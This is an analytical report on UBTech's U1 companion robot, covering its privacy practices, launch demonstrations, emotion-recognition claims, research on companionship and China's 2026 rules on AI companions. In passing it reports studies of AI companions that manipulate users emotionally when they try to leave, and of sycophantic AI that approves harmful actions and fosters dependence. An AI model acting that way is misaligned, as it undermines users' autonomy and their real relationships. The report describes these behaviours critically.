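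The company could reduce how much the robot sends to the cloud by having it remove names, select only the notes it needs, or answer simple remarks with its small onboard model. Each of these would fit "minimal cloud dependency".

The app raises the same problem before the robot is delivered, when the memories can only be stored on the customer's phone, a server or both.

Listening without a wake word is easier to reconcile with local processing. A small program in the robot could detect speech, check whether it was meant for the robot and discard the rest without saving it. But to do this, it would have to process everything said nearby, including what visitors say. A microphone switch would stop that, but the robot would then be unable to hear its owner.

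### Deleting, exporting and training

According to KrASIA, users can view, export and delete their data at any time. But if the owner deletes a conversation about the hospital, the robot may still store a summary of that month, a list of her moods and a note that phone calls from her mother make her anxious. Full deletion would have to remove all of these, plus the embeddings and any copies in the app or on a server. An export that contained only her own words would leave out the robot's inferences about her.

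Export also matters if the robot breaks. 新浪极客前线's *优必选·优世界U1机器人伴侣官方正品 11.98万起售后为何成核心风险？* (2026), an online post with many shaky estimates, fairly points out that as of the day after the launch, UBTech had not promised that memories would survive a new mainboard or a move to another robot. If the only copy is in the robot, a hardware fault could erase years of memories.

UBTech's Jiao Jichao told 罗 (2026), for *热点回应丨“赛博伴侣”走进现实了？*, that the company does not collect training material directly from users and instead trains on digital people generated in a simulation. But Jiao was explaining how the robot learned to match its lips and expressions to its words. Simulated faces are good material for that, but much less useful for learning how a real person sounds when hiding disappointment. Chen argues that a "cultivation" model needs a lot of real interaction data. A promise not to train on data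 stored in the robot would also not settle what UBTech may do with text that reaches its servers.

The company has commercial reasons to want a detailed memory. According to 李, Zhou said at the launch that such a robot would know which sports star he likes and which meat he prefers, and would recommend services to him unprompted. An owner might welcome that, but she would need to know whether a suggestion was based on her preferences or paid for by a seller.

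### The missing policy

UBTech does not seem to have published a privacy policy for the U1, which would normally settle many of these points. humanoid.guide noted after the launch that the press release gave no detail on data governance beyond the three layers. According to 每日经济新闻, the terms on JD.com in June covered a refundable deposit and the adults-only rule. The product description mentioned locally encrypted memory. In its company-wide privacy statement, UBTech says it has a data protection officer and will promptly notify people affected by a leak.

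The same thing happened earlier with a simpler product, UBTech's coding robots for children. Mozilla Foundation reviewers spent hours looking for a privacy policy that covered the robots' app, according to *Ubtech Jimu Robot Kits* (2021).

The closest current document is UBTech's *AI LINKY Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers a cheaper product, a talking device that sings, dances and helps with English practice. The device sends voice recordings to Alibaba's cloud for speech recognition and uses Alibaba's Qwen language model for conversation. UBTech saves the conversations as the device's memory "for a certain period of time" and stores personal data on servers in mainland China. Under the policy, it may use that data to improve its services and develop new features. Users can ask for deletion, but the company evaluates each request first.

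The U1 may work quite differently, since UBTech advertises local storage for it and not for AI LINKY. But the policy warns that AI LINKY cannot keep different users' conversations apart, which would matter even more for a robot that listens without a wake word. If the U1 had the same limitation and a visitor talked about her father's illness, the robot could later respond as if the owner's father were ill.

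## What have people seen the U1 do?

At its launch in Shenzhen on 30 June, the U1 answered questions aloud, turned its head and blinked, but reporters found its replies slow and its face stiff. Nobody has published a test of whether it recognises emotions. UBTech said in September that deliveries had begun, but as of early December 2026 no delivery count or owner review could be found, so almost everything known about the robot's behaviour comes from the launch.

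### Talking to the robots at the launch

UBTech put dozens of U1s on display and let the audience talk to them. 郑 and 胡 (2026), reporters for the business news outlet Yicai, describe the experience in *最高近百万元的“赛博伴侣”，谁会买单？*. The skin was smooth and slightly sticky, and standing in front of a robot felt like being stared at. The blinking looked mechanical. The robots usually paused for several seconds before answering a question, and their mouths moved only a little, roughly in time with the words.

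杨 and 王, who also covered the event, describe the delay as slight and some of the faces as unnatural. *99万的AI伴侣只卖给成年人，优必选先给自己出难题* (唐辰同学, 2026) gives a harsher account that draws on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A U1 playing a receptionist introduced itself and answered questions about UBTech's history and products, but with an obvious delay, and its lips did not quite match its voice. Some conversations stalled. The skin also felt cold, although UBTech says people can feel the robot's warmth when they hug it.

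顾 watched the livestream for a Hangzhou newspaper and saw a demonstration of two robots sitting on a sofa and talking with an elderly person. The robots' speech was fluent, but their expressions were clearly stiff. UBTech chose that scene, and a prepared conversation shows little about how fast the robot answers an unexpected question.

UBTech advertises a "500-millisecond intuitive response", but the Yicai reporters waited several seconds for an answer. The company's figure could still be accurate if it covers only the robot's first movement, as humanoid.guide's catalogue entry suggests.

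The processor is probably not the main cause of the delay. 郑 and 胡 also report that the U1 has 200 TOPS of computing power, enough for a small language model to read a short prompt in a few hundredths of a second. The software may have been waiting to make sure the speaker had finished, picking one voice out of a crowd, or waiting for a busy server. A quiet living room would make it easier to pick out a voice but wouldn't necessarily help with the other two.

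The second figure is the 20-millisecond limit on the delay between voice and lips. According to the International Telecommunication Union, which sets broadcasting standards, viewers notice a mismatch when the sound comes about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. Nobody in the hall should have noticed a 20-millisecond delay. Either the display models missed the target, or observers were reacting to the shape of the mouth instead of its timing. The small mouth movements that 郑 and 胡 saw fit the second explanation. UBTech's engineers told them that silicone does not move in proportion to the mechanism underneath, which makes a face hard to control.

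### Which model was on stage?

The launch also included a catwalk show and a dance with a human partner to music from *La La Land*. 郑 and 胡 described the dancing as smooth but still a little mechanical, while 杨 and 王 thought the walking was very mechanical. Some people online complained that the robots did not match the company's earlier promotional images.

*99 万元赛博伴侣，优必选开启人形机器人“大哥大”时刻？* (数读社, 2026) describes a 175-centimetre U1 Pro that raised its right hand and waved, its fingers curling almost like a person's. But staff at UBTech's JD.com shop told 杨 and 王 that the Pro can move its head and neck, make facial expressions and hold a conversation, and that it cannot walk. The reported height also doesn't match either of the heights UBTech gives for its full-size figures. The waving robot was probably an Ultra, which costs at least five times as much as a Pro.

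杨 and 王 asked UBTech whether the robots on the catwalk were Ultras or Pros, but had received no useful answer when they published. This matters to customers because the Pro was the main model people had reserved. *优必选周剑：超仿生机器人订单破万，最低11.98万起* (节点AI, 2026) reports that most of the robots on display stood still or moved only their upper bodies. It concludes that walking, reliability and battery life at home can be judged only after delivery.

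### Has anyone tested the emotion recognition?

No published account describes a test of whether the U1 can recognise how a person feels. Reporters tested its conversation and watched it move, but both can work well or badly regardless of whether it recognises emotions. In one demonstration, a robot receptionist recited its company's history, which doesn't require recognising emotions. In another, a robot reminded an old man to take his medicine, which it could do from a schedule.

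The U1's facial expressions are also easy to mistake for evidence that it recognizes emotions. When a U1 smiles at a visitor, it is displaying an emotion, which it could do on a timer. The smile would show recognition only if it depended on the visitor's mood.

杨 and 王 fairly point out in UBTech's defence that the company sells the U1 as a robot that gets to know its owner over time, so a few simple questions in a crowded hall could not show its main strengths. But this defence applies mostly to the robot's memory. UBTech also says the emotional model recognises more than twenty states, and it could have demonstrated that in minutes by asking volunteers to recall something upsetting or embarrassing and showing the model's answer on a screen.

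Even a sympathetic reply would be weak evidence. 谢 gives the example of a user who says their boss told them off, and an AI that replies that they must feel very *weiqu* (hurt by unfair treatment). A language model can produce that reply from the sentence alone, without a camera or microphone. A better test would have the same person say "My boss talked to me today" once after praise and once after a scolding, and check whether the robot's replies differed.

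### Zhou Jian on the missing data

UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, made the most informative comments on the emotional model. He told the press after the launch that the company lacked data to train it and needed to accumulate more, 郑 and 胡 report. He described recognising human emotions as a challenge for anyone entering the business. He said it would take a year or two to reach mass production and do the emotional model well, and that humanoids like the U1 might then be at the stage of the iPhone 4 or 5.

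Apple released the iPhone 4 in 2010, three years after the first iPhone. By Zhou's comparison, the U1 on sale in 2026 is an early product, and its emotional model will not be good until mid-2027 at the earliest. But UBTech advertised that model as over 90 percent accurate on the same day.

Both statements can be true. A model may score 90 percent on a narrow test while its developers know that it handles real homes poorly, and engineers usually want more data however well a model performs. But it would be odd for Zhou to say that doing it well was a year or two away if the model already outperformed every published system. The 90 percent figure therefore more likely came from an easy test.

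Zhou also had a commercial reason to stress the difficulty. He presented the emotional model as a barrier that protects UBTech from competitors, and that barrier is more valuable if competitors need years to build a similar model. Still, his statement that data is scarce is more convincing than the launch claim, because it does not flatter the product.

A shortage of data would affect some emotional states much more than others. Recordings of neutral or cheerful people are easy to find, but few people are filmed holding back their reaction to an unfair rebuke, and fewer still say afterwards what they felt. The U1's owners could in theory supply the missing recordings. Ten thousand robots used for two hours a day would pick up as much as 20,000 hours of home life daily. But UBTech promises to store interaction data locally, and recordings without reliable labels would be of limited use for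 training.

### How UBTech has answered its critics

The battery drew the most ridicule. People complained online that a 990,000-yuan companion could not last the night, and UBTech replied that a battery life of two to four hours was typical of full-size humanoid robots, according to TechNode.

That is a reasonable defence of the Ultra, which has to power its legs. It is weaker for the Lite and the Pro, which have far fewer motors and do not walk. UBTech's factory robot, the Walker S2, also avoids the problem by changing its own battery. A Pro on a sofa could perhaps stay plugged in, but someone in the robot hardware business told 谢 that the casing tends to get hot during charging. UBTech has not said whether owners can use the robot while it charges.

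UBTech also denied that the U1 is a boyfriend, girlfriend or romantic partner. It called the robot an emotional companion and said the Chinese authorities support this use. Zhou separately answered questions about whether the product was a "silicone doll", as 吴 (2026) reports in *优必选超仿生人形机器人11.98万起，周剑回应“硅胶娃娃”质疑*.

The company's marketing makes the denial hard to accept fully. It announced the brand on an unofficial lovers' day, and 顾 notes that the handsome male and glamorous female designs suggest uses beyond reception work and elder care. When reporters asked Zhou about pairing the robot with *otome* games, in which players, mostly women, pursue romantic storylines with fictional men, he said that many owners of such characters had already approached UBTech, and that the company might enter that market if the technology and ethics allowed it. UBTech does not sell the U1 as a partner, but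 it clearly knows that some customers want a robot partner.

At the launch, UBTech also announced an ethics committee to review its AI and robotics work, assess risks and provide ongoing supervision. The company had started recruiting outside advisers only a week earlier, about three weeks after the presale opened, and 顾 calls the committee hasty. A committee formed that late can't have had much influence on the first version of the robot.

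### Deliveries after 16 September

By 28 September, twelve days after the planned shipping date, UBTech and its JD.com shop had given conflicting accounts of whether any robots had shipped. The company told 杨 that it was making and sending them in batches, in order of reservation. Both accounts could be true if the first batch went to business customers or buyers from other shops, but UBTech did not say how many robots had shipped.

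News searches up to early December 2026 found no later count and no review by an owner. Some people may have a U1 at home anyway. Early buyers may be few, or may not want to say online that they live with one. But a large delivery of such a conspicuous product would normally lead to at least some unboxing videos and complaints.

To meet its target of delivering 10,000 robots between 16 September and the end of the year, UBTech would have to deliver more than 90 a day. It sold about five full-size humanoids a day in the first half of 2026. The U1's head alone has 2,000 to 3,000 parts, and workers have been implanting the eyelashes by hand. 数读社 reports that Jiao Jichao, a UBTech vice-president, called production of more than 10,000 "a really big challenge". As part of the company's wider plans, Zhou wanted the capacity to make 50,000 a year in 2026, according to 杨 and 王, or in 2027, according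 to 郑 and 胡.

The number of deposits that became purchases is also unknown. The deposit was refundable, and customers who went ahead gave up the usual right in China to return an online purchase within seven days without giving a reason. A 40-year-old *otome* player in Hangzhou told 谢 that she had paid the deposit because the promotional video looked so lifelike, but wanted to think again once she saw the price. Another potential buyer told 杨 and 王 that she lost interest when UBTech did not announce a robot modelled on her favourite game character. Neither woman's reason had to do with emotion recognition, though two people are too few to show how the 13,361 orders turned out.

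No launch event could show whether owners will still use the robot after a few months. Zhou Di, a senior engineer in the science ministry's pool of experts, told 郑 and 胡 that it was more like an "advanced toy" and might sit unused once the novelty wore off.

### Was it the world's first?

Before UBTech's U1, the Japanese company SoftBank sold Pepper, a 1.2-metre household robot on wheels that it introduced in 2014 as "the world's first personal robot that reads emotions". The Conversation's *Pepper the emotional robot may just make you angry* objected at the time that psychologists did not agree on a theory of emotions and that recognition software struggled with the changing light and head angles of everyday life. Both objections also apply to the U1. SoftBank planned for Peppers to try out responses, watch how people reacted and share the results over the internet. It stopped making the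 robot in 2020, after about 27,000 units.

Later products added language models. The American company Embodied had given Moxie, its robot for children, a large language model by 2023. In 2024, Hume AI, founded by Alan Cowen, who counted 27 emotions, released a voice system built on what it called an "empathic large language model". The Chinese company AgiBot introduced its Lingxi X2 humanoid in March 2025 and said the robot could judge people's moods from their faces and voices.

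Earlier chatbots were also meant to provide long-term companionship. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Li Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft program from 2014 that recognised users' feelings and was designed to form lasting relationships with them. In 2023, Inflection AI released Pi, a chatbot that ran on the company's own language model and was meant to be a kind and supportive companion.

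| System | Year | Said to recognise emotions? | Large language model? | Offered as a companion? | Life-size body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 2014 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| XiaoIce | 2014 | Yes, mainly from text | Not originally | Yes | No body |
| Moxie | 2020 | Yes | Added later | Yes, for children | No |
| Pi | 2023 | Described as empathetic | Yes | Yes | No body |
| Hume AI's voice system | 2024 | Yes, from the voice | Yes | No, a tool for developers | No body |
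| Lingxi X2 | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Among other uses | No |
| U1 | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

UBTech calls its model the "first emotion-aware LLM designed for long-term companionship". *“陪伴型”超仿生人形机器人首发订单量破万* (刁, 2026) gives a Chinese version of the claim with the same restriction to long-term companionship. Moxie and Pi come closest to disproving it, but UBTech could answer that Moxie was a children's product that relied on a general-purpose model, and that Pi did not sort feelings into twenty-odd states. Given these distinctions, the U1 may be the first life-size companion robot sold with its maker's own emotion-recognising language model. Being first to combine these features does not make the U1 better at any of them than earlier products.

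UBTECH claims a second "first" in the press release. In the headline, it calls the U1 the world's first "mass-produced" full-size ultra-bionic humanoid, but in the text it calls the robot only the first "designed for mass production". "Ultra-bionic" is a loose marketing term, and 杨 and 王 point out that several Chinese companies, including EX Robots, already specialise in lifelike humanoids. The claim in the text is still plausible, because UBTECH planned to make far more robots than such companies usually do. The headline was premature on 1 July, when UBTECH had not yet shipped any U1s to customers.

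## What could long-term use do to people, and what do the rules require?

No published study has followed people who live with a U1. Trials of chatbots and simpler robots have mostly lasted three to twelve weeks. People became less lonely in some trials and showed no benefit in others, and the heaviest chatbot users tended to be lonelier. Since 15 July 2026, Chinese rules have required companies that offer AI companions to warn users who become dependent and to act when someone is in danger, which they can do only if their software detects the problem.

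### UBTech's case for companionship

In UBTECH's press release, Michael Tam calls companionship between people and robots "a new approach to supporting mental well-being". The release cites the number of people in China who live alone, which suggests that many people might want company but doesn't show that a robot would help them.

To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some lonely people to receive a robot and others to go without, then compare the two groups months later. They would need the second group because people often volunteer for a loneliness study when they feel especially lonely, and many would feel better a month later anyway.

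### Trials of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the best-known trial. In it, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

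The differences between the groups were small. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting both loneliness and dependence, but that advantage shrank among heavy users. In every group, those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

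Lonely people may talk to the chatbot more, so the link with heavy use does not prove that the chatbot caused the harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, while a U1 owner might spend an evening with the robot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day or to play word games. After 21 days, they found no significant difference in social health between the two groups. But people who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their social lives. If that pattern holds for robots, the U1's realistic body could strengthen its effects, whether good or bad.

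A much larger experiment gives UBTech more reason for concern. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 3,500 people, using a language model adjusted internally to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet grew more attached to them and keener to seek AI companionship in future. Using the model brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. If the U1 has a similar effect, owners could use it more and more without being any better off.

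### Trials of robots

Research on robots for older people is more encouraging, though these robots are very different from the U1. The most studied is PARO, a furry robotic seal that moves and makes noises when someone strokes or speaks to it. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (2013), Hayley Robinson and colleagues followed 40 residents of a care facility in New Zealand for 12 weeks. Those who had regular sessions with PARO became less lonely than those who did not.

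In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), Wendy Moyle and colleagues describe a larger trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. For ten weeks, some residents had three 15-minute sessions a week with PARO, others had a PARO with its robotic features switched off, and the rest had usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the disabled one. In video recordings, residents with the working seal also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had usual care. However, scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the three groups.

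Studies of companion robots often lack a useful comparison like the disabled seal. For the U1, the equivalent would be a robot that talks and smiles but has its emotion recognition switched off. If owners of both versions felt equally comforted, the emotional model would be adding little.

There is some reason to expect that result. *Animal-Assisted Therapy and Loneliness in Nursing Homes* (2008), by Marian Banks and colleagues, compared Sony's robotic dog Aibo with a living dog in a study of 38 residents. Over eight weeks, both reduced loneliness compared with no visits, and there was no significant difference between the two. Aibo could not tell embarrassment from grievance, so a robot evidently doesn't need that skill to keep someone company.

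Talking robots are closer to the U1. For *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-being* (2023), Sooyeon Jeong and colleagues gave 70 people small tabletop robots for eight weeks. One version worked only as an assistant, a second also taught exercises from positive psychology, and a third taught the same exercises while acting like a supportive friend. The friendly version improved well-being the most. This is the best evidence in UBTech's favour, because it suggests that a robot's manner matters as well as its advice. But that robot also taught a programme of exercises, and UBTech has not described one for the U1.

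ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people, starts conversations by itself, as the U1 is meant to do. In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging reported a 95 percent reduction in loneliness among ElliQ users. That figure came from the users' own reports, without a comparison group, so it is much weaker evidence than the trials.

| Device | People and length | Conversation? | Emotion recognition tested? | Human-like body? |
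|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues | 981 for 4 weeks | Yes | No | No body |
| Companion chatbot, Guingrich and Graziano | 183 for 3 weeks | Yes | No | No body |
| PARO, Moyle and colleagues | 415 for 10 weeks | No | No | No, a seal |
| Aibo, Banks and colleagues | 38 for 8 weeks | No | No | No, a dog |
| Tabletop robot, Jeong and colleagues | 70 for 8 weeks | Yes | No | No |
| U1 | No trial published | Yes | No | Yes |

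None of these trials lasted as long as the relationship UBTech is selling. Some of the novelty can wear off in twelve weeks, but a trial that short can't show whether a person living alone sees fewer friends after two years.

### Would owners become dependent?

Dependence is the most common objection to the U1. Some people quoted by Global Times feared that emotional companions would erode contact between people. 艾 (2026) argues in *优必选：一场关于“孤独与两性关系”的商业化实验* that UBTech has little reason to discourage dependence because it profits from users' attachment. The company aims the robot at people who live alone, and 艾 expects the loneliest to find it hardest to give up.

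Some companies have already acted on that incentive. 艾 cites a 2026 Harvard Business School study of conversations on six AI companion platforms. When users said they were leaving, the software used at least one emotionally manipulative tactic in more than 37 percent of the conversations. For example, it might suggest that they were leaving too soon or that the companion would be hurt. These were phone and computer apps, and nobody has accused the U1 of using such tactics. But a life-size robot that looked sad when its owner stood up would probably make leaving harder than a text message does.

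Memory can also increase attachment. 中国新闻周刊's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes a woman who told her AI partner that she loved crayfish. When she asked a week later what to have for lunch, it suggested crayfish. She doubted that a living person would have remembered. As the conversations deepened, she noticed she was coming to rely on it.

People can depend on a friend, a therapist or a television as well as on a lover, so UBTech's denial that the U1 is a romantic partner does not address the concern about dependence. Potential users offer a better reply. A woman quoted by Global Times said she would gladly buy the robot if it gave emotional support, reminded her to take medicine and called the emergency services when she fell ill. Some dependence may be acceptable for someone who has no one else to do these things.

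It also matters what support people would have without the robot. Another user in 中国新闻周刊's report turned to an AI when her family life, studies and friendships were all going badly and the people she confided in thought she was making a fuss. Taking the AI away would not have made those people more patient with her. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers should also look for ways to support people who seek this kind of comfort.

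艾 goes further and compares easy companionship to an experiment in which mice with unlimited food stopped breeding and withdrew from one another. The mice lived in a crowded enclosure they couldn't leave and had no substitute for other mice, so their behaviour is very weak evidence of how a companion robot would affect a person.

### Obedience and intimacy

Bai Huiren, who teaches philosophy at Zhejiang University, is more concerned about what owners will learn to expect from people. He told 顾 that if many people form close relationships with companion robots, they may start to see compliance as the ideal of intimacy and lose the ability to handle disagreement. They would avoid quarrels and misunderstandings, he said, but also miss the chance to grow through them.

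UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, has advertised the quality that worries Bai. In remarks quoted by 谢, he said the robot won't say "you're so annoying" and will keep its owner company whatever they want to play.

Some experimental evidence supports Bai's view. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading AI systems. According to 艾, the systems approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, and approved in nearly half of the cases that involved deception or harm. Participants who discussed a real conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace.

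That is close to the harm Bai predicts, but the researchers measured it after short conversations. Nobody knows whether the effect builds up over years or disappears the next time someone disagrees with the person. People live with obedient dogs without expecting obedience from their spouses, but the comparison is limited because a dog doesn't tell its owner that she was right in an argument.

Developers could reduce this risk by training the model to disagree. When an owner complains about her sister, the robot could ask how the sister might see it. Such responses would sometimes annoy customers. UBTech has not said whether the U1 gives them.

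Bai also questions whether a companion needs to look human, since pets and plants can give steady emotional support. The trials of PARO and Aibo suggest he is right.

### Empathy without feeling

A third objection is that the robot only pretends to care. 谢 writes that current emotional models have learned empathetic phrasing but do not believe that a user who complains about being scolded was treated unfairly. 艾 cites the philosopher Liu Yuedi, who sees a paradox in the attempt to give AI emotions, and concludes that the better a machine simulates feeling, the further it gets from real feeling.

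The U1 could affect people even if it has no feelings, just as novels and recorded songs comfort people. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies from other people. The effect weakened when recipients learned that an AI had written the replies.

Simulated empathy can comfort people, but part of the comfort depends on not thinking about where it comes from. A U1's owner knows it is a robot but may not have that in mind late at night. Honesty requires occasional reminders, even if they make the robot less comforting, and Chinese law now requires them too.

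### Robots that copy a particular person

UBTech's plan to donate 100 robots that copy a particular person's face and voice raises harder questions than the ordinary U1 does. According to the company's release, the robots will also have dedicated memory systems and provide "structured psychological support services".

The release does not say whether the people being recreated will be living or dead. 艾 reports that they will be dead relatives and friends, and that recipients will include older people living alone, parents who have lost their only child, and the families of people honoured as martyrs. UBTECH's own list includes children growing up apart from a parent, who may well be alive and working in another city.

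艾 argues that a copy of a dead person lets the mourner postpone the farewell and so may delay acceptance of the loss. Not all psychologists agree that healthy mourning requires letting go. The essays in *Continuing Bonds* (1996), edited by Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman, describe many bereaved people who live well while keeping a relationship with the dead through memories, rituals or imagined conversations. But unlike a photograph, a robot with a dead son's voice would produce new sentences that he never said, and his mother could come to remember them as his.

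中国新闻周刊 reported a case that shows why a companion chatbot can appeal to people and how losing one can hurt them. A woman whose boyfriend had died in a car crash in June cloned his voice in a chatbot and entered details of his character and their life together. Its replies were formulaic and didn't capture how he talked, but they were enough for her. Four days after she finished setting it up, the company announced it was closing the service, and she felt she had lost him again.

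If the U1's larger model runs on a server, a donated robot will need that server for as long as the family keeps it, and could stop working if the server shuts down. Embodied, the maker of the Moxie robot, announced in December 2024 that it was closing and that its robots would stop working without its servers.

UBTech may also find the faces hard to make. Staff at its JD.com shop told 顾 that customers could choose only hair, clothing and make-up, because the design and moulds would not allow other changes in the near future. The company could still make 100 special heads by hand for a charity, but it hasn't explained how it will choose the families, get consent from the people it copies or take back a robot that makes someone's grief worse.

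### The ethics committee

UBTech told 林 and 彭 on 6 July that its new ethics committee would cover research, design, manufacturing, advertising, sales and use (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026). It presented this as a step ahead of the rest of the industry, which lacks mature ethical standards for humanoid robots.

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Chinese regulators issued measures in March 2026 that require organisations to set up ethics committees if their AI work may pose ethical risks. Experts must also review some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) dates the measures' publication to 2 April, when they also took effect. Both requirements seem likely to apply to the U1, because it interprets its owner's moods and tries to improve them.

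Neither 顾 nor 林 and 彭 name any of the committee's members or decisions. The donation plan would be a good first case. If the committee published its reasons for approving, changing or stopping the plan, outsiders could judge how independent the committee is.

### What China's rules cover

Five Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic interaction services on 10 April 2026. The Measures apply to AI services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction while imitating a person's character, thinking and communication style. According to a full translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026), they cover care, companionship and support through text, images, sound, video and similar means. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research unless these involve continuing emotional interaction.

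The Measures do not mention robots, but the U1 clearly fits their definition. In 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University says that long-term memory and a set character can create continuing emotional interaction. UBTech advertises both features, and told 林 and 彭 that it treats the Measures as its minimum standard. The Measures might not cover a U1 that only greets visitors in a showroom, and would not cover one sold to a customer in another country.

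The Measures forbid companies from flattering users excessively, inducing emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, or manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. Companies also may not offer a service with the goal of replacing social contact. UBTech can argue that the U1 supplements human contact, but its advertising has to match that claim.

Most of the specific duties are easier to check:

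| Subject | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a person |
| Long sessions | Remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use |
| Leaving | Stop promptly when a user asks, including by voice, without prolonging the conversation |
| Personal data | Protect it with measures such as encryption, let users copy and delete it, and share it with others only with consent or where the law allows |
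| Training | Get separate consent before using sensitive personal data from conversations to train a model, unless the law provides otherwise |
| Older users | Give guidance on healthy use, display safety risks clearly and answer requests for help |
| Closure | Tell users in advance, or publish a notice promptly if that is impossible |

The rule on leaving would forbid the kind of farewell that the Harvard researchers recorded. The rule on training limits the use of owners' recordings, an obvious solution to Zhou's shortage of data, because recordings of an owner in distress would often count as sensitive.

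The time reminder suits an app better than a robot. A U1 with a two-hour battery would run down about when the first reminder was due. If it stays plugged in and listens all day, UBTech has to decide whether "continuous use" includes the hours when nobody talks to it.

The rules for children are stricter. Companies may not offer minors virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other companion services. If UBTech gave a child a robot with her absent mother's face and voice, the robot would almost certainly count as a virtual relative. UBTech could comply by giving the robot to an adult in the family, but only if the company kept the child from using it as a virtual relative.

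### Duties that depend on reading the owner

The company needs only a clock to give the two-hour reminder. Other duties require it to recognise something about the user, and the emotional model could matter legally for those.

If a company finds a user in extreme emotional distress, it must promptly respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the company must provide help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must also display a prominent warning, such as a pop-up, when it finds signs of excessive dependence. The U1 would presumably have to speak the warning or send it to the owner's phone.

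| What the system must recognise | If it misses the sign | If it sees one that isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme distress | The owner gets small talk when she needs help | Someone shouting at a football match hears advice about a crisis |
| Danger of suicide or self-harm | Nobody calls her family | Her family gets a frightening call, and she may stop confiding in the robot |
| Major financial loss | A fraudster may take more of her money | Her relatives learn about her finances for no reason |
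| Excessive dependence | The habit grows without a warning | A contented owner hears repeatedly that her companion is a machine |
| A user under 18 | A child gets a virtual partner | An adult loses access to the service |

A small error rate would still matter. Suppose UBTech reaches its goal of 10,000 deliveries and ten owners are in real danger one evening. Even a system good enough to recognise nine of them would needlessly frighten about 100 families if it also raised the alarm for 1 percent of the other owners.

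UBTech could avoid most of those calls by having the robot ask the owner before it contacts anyone. But in a real emergency, she might say she was fine, and the robot would have to assess whether that was true. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University suggested a graded response, in which the system would offer support when the risk is ordinary and alert the chosen contact only when it is serious.

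Regulators have not said how much distress or dependence should prompt a company to intervene. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told 林 and 彭 that the lack of a measurable threshold for either makes this the hardest part of the new rules. A company may break the rules if it intervenes too late, but intervening too early will annoy its customers and invade their privacy.

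The U1's advertised skill only partly matches these duties. They require software to catch rare, serious states, not to tell embarrassment from grievance, and an accuracy figure averaged over twenty emotions does not show how well it catches those states. Dependence may not show in the face at all. An owner who talks to the robot for six hours a day, has stopped inviting visitors and gets upset when the battery dies is probably dependent, and a usage log would show most of this.

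A user's words would often be the best evidence of danger too, because talk of wanting to die is a clearer signal than any facial expression. The emotional model would be most useful when the user's words are harmless but their voice and posture have changed over several weeks. False alarms are also hardest to rule out in those cases.

*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and argues that they should also consider mental state. The special protections are for minors and older people, so a depressed man of 40 gets only the general ones, although UBTech has customers like him in mind when it cites rates of mental illness among people who live alone. But a rule based on mental state would give companies a reason to assess every user's mental health, and many people would not want a robot to do that.

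The Measures require a company that launches a companion service to assess its safety and send a report to the internet regulator in its province. The report must cover how the service identifies and handles users in extreme states. UBTech should therefore have already written a safety assessment of the U1, but the Measures do not require it to publish one.

### Penalties and enforcement

If another law sets a penalty for a violation, regulators apply that law. Otherwise, they can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If the company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed.

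The highest fine is only slightly more than the price of one U1 Pro. An order to stop the service would hurt UBTech far more, because the robot can't work as a companion without its language model.

The Measures had effects before they took force. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the custom chatbot features in Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, and Tencent had closed Yuanbao's on 30 June. Zhang Linghan told 林 and 彭 that the platforms had too many user-made characters to check, so closing the feature was the safe choice. 程 (2026) found in *告别“赛博恋人”？* that people could still open existing characters in both apps on the afternoon of the 15th, though Doubao no longer let them create new ones. Doubao had removed the section by evening.

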